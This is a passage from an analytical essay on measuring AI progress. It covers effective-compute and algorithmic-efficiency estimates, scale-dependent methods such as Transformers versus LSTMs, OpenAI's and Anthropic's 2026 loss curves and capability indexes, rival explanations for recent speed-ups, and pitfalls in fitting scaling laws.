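and one percent more of either input raises effective compute by one percent. The elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency then equals the elasticity with respect to compute, whatever the shape of F. Cunningham and colleagues use this equality to apply the ECI slope, which they estimated from compute, to algorithms.

The shortcut is useful because nobody can observe A directly. Researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, much as economists calculate productivity. But the equality holds only if a new method saves the same share of compute in training runs of every size. On a plot of capability against log compute, such a method shifts the line to the left. A method that makes the line steeper saves a larger share in large runs than in small ones. In that case, A depends on T, and the two elasticities can differ.

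Distillation violates the assumption in the other direction. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, for 3 percent of the training compute. This saves a lot of compute for anyone who wants to nearly match BERT. It doesn't help a developer who already trains at BERT's scale build a more capable model, because the small model learns from the large one.

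### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced a widely used estimate from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the parameters and data in the Chinchilla formula with effective amounts that grow every year:

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b when N and D stay the same. In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose almost threefold a year. The 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly growth of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

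This estimate holds fixed the loss on a few standard text collections and leaves out everything after pretraining. The formula also assumes the point at issue, that the saving depends on the year and not on the size of the run. Ho and colleagues tried alternatives in which the exponents could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well (R² of 0.88 to 0.91, against about 0.91), so the historical data don't show whether the line moves sideways or gets steeper.

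Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold a year holds the time horizon fixed instead, so it includes some of the gains from later stages of training. Because they derive it from their compute elasticity of 0.454, any error in that elasticity carries over to the rate of progress. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, using the other two elasticities that hold methods fixed, 0.41 and 0.55, would change the estimate to 4.7-fold and 2.2-fold a year, respectively.

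Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, estimates progress across all stages of training at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 50. He based this judgement on earlier studies, not on a new measurement. His estimate is higher than the other two partly because it counts all of post-training, including reasoning training. One study listed in the essay found that reasoning training improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

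All of these estimates are uncertain. The 2024 study assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, and Epoch AI reports an argument that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Public figures on post-training compute are too scarce to show a trend. Developers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make their methods look better than they are.

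A tenfold efficiency gain each year also seems too fast for the number of new ideas. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ about a millionfold in efficiency, although their designs are not radically different. The essay offers two explanations: much of the gain came from better data, and some inventions save more compute as training runs grow.

### Gains that grow with the training run

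Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which shares several authors with "Meek Models". They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version to see how much worse the model does. They used a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

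Most of the components they tested saved little:

- Moving normalisation, a step that keeps the network's internal values in a workable range, from after each layer's main operation to before it saved 1.87-fold.
- AdamW, the usual optimiser, saved 1.67-fold compared with the older stochastic gradient descent.
- A newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44-fold.
- A newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, saved 1.17-fold.
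- The choice between common learning-rate schedules made less than 5 percent difference.

The savings from four changes made since the original 2017 Transformer also overlapped. They would have totalled 3.55-fold if the separate effects had multiplied, but the actual saving was 1.33-fold, so combining the results of separate ablations exaggerates progress. The researchers suggest that modern components work well together, so an old part does more damage in a modern model than it did in its original setting.

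*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar limit for a larger model, with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Both results are far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grow with scale. They compared Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before the Transformer, of up to 20.5 million parameters. Reducible loss fell with compute at an exponent of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ operations. To match a Transformer trained with roughly 30 times that many operations, an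 LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as that larger Transformer run.

So the change of architecture raised the elasticity of reducible loss by more than a third. Returns to compute can fall within each generation of methods but stay level, or even rise, from one generation to the next. The later changes to the Transformer barely changed the elasticity. A version with the four old components had an exponent of −0.089. Even that small difference would nearly double the saving over a millionfold increase in compute, but the experiments cover too short a range for that estimate to be reliable.

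The other gain that grows with scale comes from correcting how developers split compute between parameters and data. A developer that followed the 2020 advice would have trained models that were too large, by a margin that grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants to calculate how much compute the corrected split saves. Their formula gives a saving of 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. Nobody knows how closely most developers followed the old advice, so the historical saving may have been smaller.

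These results, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations (the compute of a typical notable model in 2023), give a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. That total is the product of a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7-fold from the better split and 2.6-fold from everything else. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same inventions give a gain of only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Large developers therefore gained much more from the same published ideas than small ones did.

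The extrapolation covers more than four powers of ten, so the total is very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, the total would be 485-fold, and if it were 25 percent larger, about 36,000-fold, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated further, to 10²³ operations, and gave more than 20,000-fold. The measurements are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute in small models, but weak evidence for how large that advantage is at the frontier.

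Other inventions also change in value with scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold saving in compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a law in which the saving depends on the amount of compute, and predicts a saving of more than sevenfold at 10²² operations. In the paper's test of this prediction, a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token slightly outperformed a conventional model with 6.1 billion parameters when both were trained on the same trillion tokens. This supports the sevenfold saving at one size, but a single pair of models can't show how the saving grows.

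Data filtering, by contrast, helps less as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) studied models trained on captioned images and found that keeping only the best 10 to 20 percent of the data worked best at the smallest compute budget. With 20 times the compute, keeping more of the data worked better, because the model had to repeat the small, clean set too often. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough compute, language models did best on unfiltered data.

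When efficiency gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this rate for a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. The growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from the models getting bigger, since nothing new is invented during this period.

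### What happens when compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The function min(A, T) returns the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them.

| Algorithms, A | Compute, T | Capability | Elasticity with respect to A | Elasticity with respect to T |
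|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250,000 | 0 | 2 |

While A is below T, the model behaves exactly as the effective-compute assumption requires. Once A passes T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. When compute rises from 100 to 500, the previously unused algorithmic gains take effect and capability grows 25-fold. A researcher who compared the last two rows would measure a compute elasticity of 2 and, assuming symmetry, assign the same value to algorithms, whose true elasticity is zero.

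Real algorithms probably lie between this case and full symmetry. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the LSTM study to estimate how much progress would remain without growth in compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Counting from 2017, the doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers, so progress since then would be much slower.

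These figures cover only methods that lower pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured how the compute it saves changes with scale. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more plausible explanation for that than older algorithms that needed larger runs to help.

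### Better data or better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of better algorithms and better data by training old model recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They used public recipes (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

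Loss doesn't work for this comparison because the training text changes too. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and newer recipes to using 3.7 times. The two effects were largely independent, and adding them explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the savings multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

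That is slower than the threefold estimate from 2024, but the periods and measures differ. The experiment starts after the switch to Transformers, so it excludes the largest gain in the LSTM study. It also tests models on answering questions, and developers chose some of the newer filters because they improve such scores. Filtering can make a model better at answering school science questions without making it better at predicting ordinary web text.

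It is uncertain whether data would still matter more than recipes in a large training run, and Patel and Han doubt it. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Frontier developers also train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the compute-optimal rule recommends, so strict filtering would force them to repeat the same text many times. Many advances in model design matter mainly because they keep large runs stable and fit them into memory, benefits that experiments with small models barely measure.

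The larger size of the newer collections, however, should become more valuable with scale, even as strict filtering becomes less so. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A run of 10²¹ operations needs about 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes through OpenWebText.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of training sets that provides some evidence from larger runs. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the study's researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. Data quality therefore still matters at those scales, but the exact ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 applies only to small models and these benchmarks.

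### Would progress slow down at fixed compute?

Even if many algorithms depend on scale, the resulting error in the estimated growth rate of algorithmic efficiency may be small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the error depends on how long a developer waits between measurements. Researchers use this growth rate to help estimate the return to research, so overestimating it would make a runaway acceleration on fixed hardware look too likely.

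Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the scaling curve for their previous methods. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the efficiency gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

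The bias stays small because last year's curve already includes the benefits of older inventions at the larger scale. Only the newest methods can inflate the result, and only over one year's growth in compute. Still, the correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter in Davidson's example, and a new method as dependent on scale as the Transformer would cause a larger error. The exponents in the LSTM study imply that tripling compute raises the Transformer's measured compute saving by about half, while a thousandfold increase raises it about 15-fold.

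Frequent measurement therefore helps a great deal if companies work this way. Davidson doesn't know whether they do, and asks them to publish results for new methods at the previous year's compute. The defence also barely applies to the public estimates, because most of them compare models released many years apart.

Cunningham and colleagues instead object that researchers may have found algorithms that help large training runs more than small ones because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress at small scale may therefore be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve if they concentrated on it.

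The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 offers some support. It amounts to about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed, modest level of performance, far more than the 1.3-fold a year that the LSTM study found for small runs. But training time can also fall when programmers make better use of the same chips, which doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Epoch AI is more doubtful and asks why researchers haven't already found such methods if they are easy to find. Forethought thinks the answer could change with scale. Larger training runs may open up kinds of algorithms that nobody can usefully test today, so progress after a future halt in compute growth could be faster or slower than the past suggests. DeepSeek comes closest to a real test, because export controls limited its access to advanced chips. According to Josephson, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours,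 compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best in large runs.

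## Frontier trends over time

Developers rarely disclose how much compute their newest models used, but release dates are known, so researchers can plot the best score so far against time instead of compute. The slope then depends on how fast effort grows, where effort means effective compute and so includes better methods. Under a power law, the growth rate of capability is the elasticity multiplied by the growth rate of effort. For an index such as ECI, the points gained per year equal the points per tenfold increase in effort multiplied by the number of tenfold increases per year.

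Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9 ECI points, as in the comparison of Llama models. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and the index gains about 10 points a year. That gain would double if effective compute grew about 180-fold a year, or if each tenfold increase added 18 points. A new method that added 10 points once would also make the trend look steeper, raising average growth over two years by 5 points a year with no change in the elasticity or the underlying growth of effort. Over a year or two, these three changes can look much the same on a plot of the index against time.

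### The break in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both dates fall near the arrival of reasoning models.

Epoch AI also compared four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best. Progress on the fourth, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, a setting that developers may have neglected in recent reinforcement learning.

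If two separate lines describe the data, the frontier sped up because a faster-improving kind of model overtook a slower one. The faster line can be steep without an unusually high elasticity, because reinforcement-learning compute grew so quickly. It started from a tiny base and grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. At that rate, the trend can be steep even if each tenfold increase adds only a few points. Developers also began to use much more inference compute in the same months, so we can't tell from the timing which change mattered most.

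Scores from before the break are also less certain than later ones. Epoch AI estimates the original GPT-4's score at 125.8, with an interval from 115 to 133, while o3's interval is five points wide.

Time horizons have a different weakness, which is that equal proportional increases are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate difficulty to the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that easy range on the way to o3's 110 minutes, which could have inflated the growth rate on either side of the 2024 break.

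Errors in the human timings affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time could change.

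### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki's November 2026 article added a series for base models, which leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news. At those losses, the models assigned the correct token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37 and 40 percent, respectively. Later models went below 0.8. A model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

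In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The series covers 13 models, and they fitted it with a line that bends once, excluding an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend.

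The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 does not match this fit well. A slope of 0.022 a year implies a total fall of 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, depending on which 2022 date is used for GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fit implies for the whole period, then barely moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 is close on OpenAI's chart to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, and that the loss starts falling again with GPT-5.3.

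The first segment therefore averages a sharp drop and a long plateau. The 2026 rate is far more than seven times the rate during the plateau alone, but at most about twice the rate during the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The plateau may be partly an artefact of GPT-4o's new tokenizer, since Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of about 0.96, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement of about 0.05. Correcting for the tokenizer would make the early trend steeper and the ratio smaller. It would not remove the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

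### What the fall implies about effective compute

If the loss follows a power law with exponent κ and no floor, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 takes (0.9/0.8)^(1/κ) times the effective compute. That is about 10 times as much if κ is 0.05, and about 3 times if κ is 0.10. The table adds two cases with a floor, using the exponent from the Chinchilla refit. All the exponents and floors are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. The last two columns give the yearly growth in effective compute that would produce METR's two slopes over this range.

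| Floor | Exponent | Effective compute for a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 | Yearly growth implied by 0.022 a year | Yearly growth implied by 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 10.5 times | 1.7-fold | 40-fold |
| none | 0.10 | 3.2 times | 1.3-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.178 | 5.0 times | 1.4-fold | 12-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.178 | 49 times | 2.4-fold | 435-fold |

In the first three rows, the 2026 pace requires effective compute to grow between 6-fold and 40-fold a year, a range that includes the ordinary growth of 13.5-fold from the opening example. The earlier pace requires growth of less than twofold a year, although frontier training compute alone was growing more than fourfold. On these assumptions, the period before 2026 is the odd one, because OpenAI's base models improved as if effective compute were hardly growing. The trend could therefore have become seven times steeper with no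 change in the elasticity.

The last row shows how much this depends on the irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code were as high as 0.7, ordinary growth in effort could not explain the recent pace, because a loss of 0.8 would be close to the limit and each further reduction would need a huge increase in effort.

### Anthropic's loss curve and internal index

Kaplan answered Pachocki's article on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and ECI trend. oaoage reports that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

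Kaplan considers loss a good research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three objections to using it to limit AI development. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can alter the measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The first two objections apply equally to reading the loss curve as a record of progress.

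Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, but score 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, the company's internal index. That is a gain of 10 points in about eight months, or 15 points a year. An elasticity of capability calculated from the loss would be meaningless over that period, because the loss hardly changed.

METR also examined AECI itself, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR says it is confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. That leaves better methods, a higher return to compute, more reinforcement learning or a one-time step as possible causes.

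METR rejects a one-time step as the whole explanation. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, to check how firmly the scores support this. The result depends heavily on Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the scores quite well. Delaying the change until ten weeks after the first Mythos model gave a slope 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay's best guess is that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, but was only about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

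The choice of models affects the slope too. dprkay found a trend of 27 to 29 points a year for the Mythos models and 34.8 without them. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up partly through distillation from Mythos.

A rate of 29 points a year is hard to reconcile with the slopes from older released models. AECI scores are close to ECI scores, so the earlier estimates give a rough conversion. Effective compute would have to grow about 86-fold a year at the highest of those estimates, 15 points per tenfold increase, and about 1,700-fold at 9 points. Efficiency may have grown very fast. The older slopes also mostly describe pretraining compute, and a developer that expands reinforcement learning can gain points without using much more of it.

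### Why the loss and the indexes broke at different times

ECI growth sped up in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was on its plateau. It did not speed up again when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's index, the MCI, which shows no matching break either.

The record scores that Epoch AI lists are consistent with this. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June, a rate of 13 points a year since GPT-5.4 Pro. Extrapolating from GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o would give a much faster rate. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points of AECI with a loss reduction of 0.028, and at that ratio a fall of 0.156 a year would by itself add 56 points a year.

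A research note that METR published on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, offers a hypothesis to explain this. Besides differing in loss, models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost the same, and the balance between the two kinds of progress has varied among OpenAI's models. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. METR's research notes get less review than its full reports.

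The hypothesis fits 2024 and 2025 easily, since scores rose while the loss stayed flat. It fits 2026 only if gains from using more tokens slowed just as the loss began to fall, or if the lower loss raised scores less than GPT-4.5's advantage suggests. The record scores above end only a few months after the loss began to fall, so a delayed effect on the index remains possible.

Ivanov's results give a better idea of how the two measures normally relate. In a regression on loss and release date across 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, scores at a fixed loss rose 6.9 points a year, about half the open-weight frontier's 13.3. Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the choice made little difference. That weakens the criticism that OpenAI's chart mainly reflects a growing share of code in the training data, although the test did not include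 OpenAI's models.

### Three rival explanations

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread that now covers the 2026 debate, argues that each laboratory sped up once, when it began reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. In each case the slope roughly doubled, then stayed straight. The industry-wide break in 2024 was then really a break at OpenAI, which overtook everyone else and became the frontier.

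Epoch AI's published scores allow a simple check. The rates below come from the first and last model in each row.

| Laboratory | Models | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | March 2022 to May 2024 | 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | May 2024 to August 2025 | 18 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11 |
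| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1 | June 2024 to August 2025 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

The pattern is close to what nostalgebraist describes. OpenAI's rate jumped in 2024 and then held roughly steady, while Anthropic's hardly changed until the second half of 2025. The early rates are rough because Claude 2's interval runs from 106 to 126, and Epoch AI has revised the index between the older and newest scores.

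If this explanation is right, the recent speed-up at Anthropic is little evidence that AI systems are helping with research. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break in 2024 to coding agents, which were much weaker then. But the Sonnet models are hard to reconcile with this explanation. By February 2025 they had gained 10 points with almost no change in loss, so Anthropic was already getting a lot from later stages of training. And since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, it can't directly explain why the loss of OpenAI's base models fell in 2026.

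In *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that a backlog of unused improvements explains that fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the accumulated improvements and use compute that it had not been able to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a large training run or several overlapping ones. gw doesn't consider this explanation proven, but treats it as the default that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

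The loss figures support gw's account. Loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5, at 0.99, to the 2026 model, at 0.76, which is slower than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's loss is still no lower than it would be if it had kept falling at that earlier rate. The effective compute calculation also supports the account, because it makes the plateau look stranger than the recovery. A backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that change is less clear.

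AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest consequences. Better tools would let researchers find more improvements, so algorithmic efficiency would grow faster, but the elasticity of capability with respect to effective compute could stay the same. METR's finding that training compute did not speed up at Anthropic fits this explanation, but it also fits reinforcement learning and a larger research staff. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two.

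The timing is uncertain too. A new model takes time to affect its successors, because researchers must learn to use it and the next training run must finish. dprkay guesses that algorithmic progress takes three to six months longer to show up through pretraining than through later training. If the acceleration began with Mythos, help from Mythos itself can hardly have caused it, so dprkay considers Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a more plausible starting point. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Even if that happens, AI may not have caused the drop in 2026.

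These accounts predict different trends for 2027. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog of old ideas, its loss should fall more slowly once they run out. If reinforcement learning caused a single speed-up, each laboratory should stay on a straight line at its new slope. If AI assistance is strong enough to build on itself, the slopes should keep getting steeper. Benchmarks could hide some of this steepening. Their designers react to new models, as dprkay notes, and this may bias the indexes towards straight lines.

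Knowing the training compute for each model would help sooner. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, more compute would account for the break. If their curve had the same shape but was shifted towards less compute, that would mean more efficient methods, and a steeper curve would mean a higher return to compute.

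## Whether fitted slopes hold outside their range

A curve through OpenAI's models would describe only the range those models cover, even with compute on the horizontal axis. To test whether a slope holds beyond that range, researchers have to fit it to small runs, predict the result of a much larger run, and compare the prediction with the actual result.

### How a close fit can mislead

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, includes a toy simulation in a discussion of why scaling laws are tricky to fit. Much of the trouble comes from the floor. Take an invented law close to the Chinchilla refit,

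L = 1.82 + 1.68 × C^(−0.178)

where C is compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations. A researcher has four runs, at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, with losses of 3.50, 2.94, 2.56 and 2.31. Not knowing the floor, the researcher assumes one, subtracts it from each loss and fits a straight line to the remainders on logarithmic axes.

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest error on the four runs | Predicted loss at 10²² | Predicted loss at 10²⁵ |
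|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.060 | 1.9% | 1.98 | 1.31 |
| 1.50 | 0.131 | 0.9% | 2.09 | 1.74 |
| 1.70 | 0.156 | 0.4% | 2.12 | 1.84 |
| 1.82 (true) | 0.178 | 0% | 2.15 | 1.92 |
| 1.90 | 0.197 | 0.4% | 2.16 | 1.97 |

The line without a floor fits closely (R² = 0.986), but at 10²⁵ operations it predicts a loss far below the lowest that any amount of compute could reach. It also predicts that reaching a loss of 1.9 takes about 2 × 10²² operations, but the true figure is about 1,400 times higher.

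These errors would go unnoticed in real data, because training the same model again from different random starting values can change its loss by up to 4 percent, which is more than any error in the third column. One extra run at 10²² operations would probably show that the fit needs a floor, since the prediction without one is 8 percent too low. That run would do little to distinguish a floor of 1.70 from one of 1.90, because their predictions differ by only 2 percent at 10²², though they differ by 7 percent at 10²⁵.

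Besides the floor, researchers have to choose the equation, the training setup and the fitting method. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed about 50 scaling-law papers and found that such choices can change a study's conclusions. They also found that most papers leave out details needed to reproduce the fit.

Even if the floor were known, a fitted slope might not hold outside its range. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes the loss to several causes. One is interference between the many features a model must store in a limited width, and the loss from it shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. If the loss from the other causes shrinks more slowly, it makes up a growing share of the total as models get larger, and a slope fitted to small models will be too steep for large ones.

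### Broken power laws

A fitted slope can also be too shallow. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes image classifiers trained on between 1 and 800 pictures of each of 1,000 kinds of object. Accuracy stayed close to random guessing when there were very few pictures, but errors fell as a power law once there were more. A researcher who had seen results from only the smallest training sets might have concluded that extra data was useless.

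In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves like this, which they called a broken neural scaling law. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is an error or loss, x is the input, a is the floor and d is the value of x at the break. Well below d, y − a falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁, so the curve is steeper after the break if c₁ is positive and shallower if c₁ is negative. The constant f sets how gradual the change is.

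The formula describes a break well once the data reach it, but data from before the break may show almost no sign of it. Differentiating the formula shows that the share of the change in slope that has happened by x is u/(1 + u), where u = (x/d)^(1/f). With f at 0.25, the share is 0.01 percent at a tenth of d, 6 percent at half of d and 94 percent at twice d. A researcher whose largest run was at a tenth of d would therefore measure a constant elasticity across all their runs.

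A model's performance on a task can keep improving with scale even when its loss flattens. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss of image-generating models flattened as it approached its floor. When the researchers trained the same models further to classify images, classification performance kept following a power law in model size, without flattening. A flattening loss is therefore weak evidence that a particular skill will stop improving.

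### Predictions compared with results

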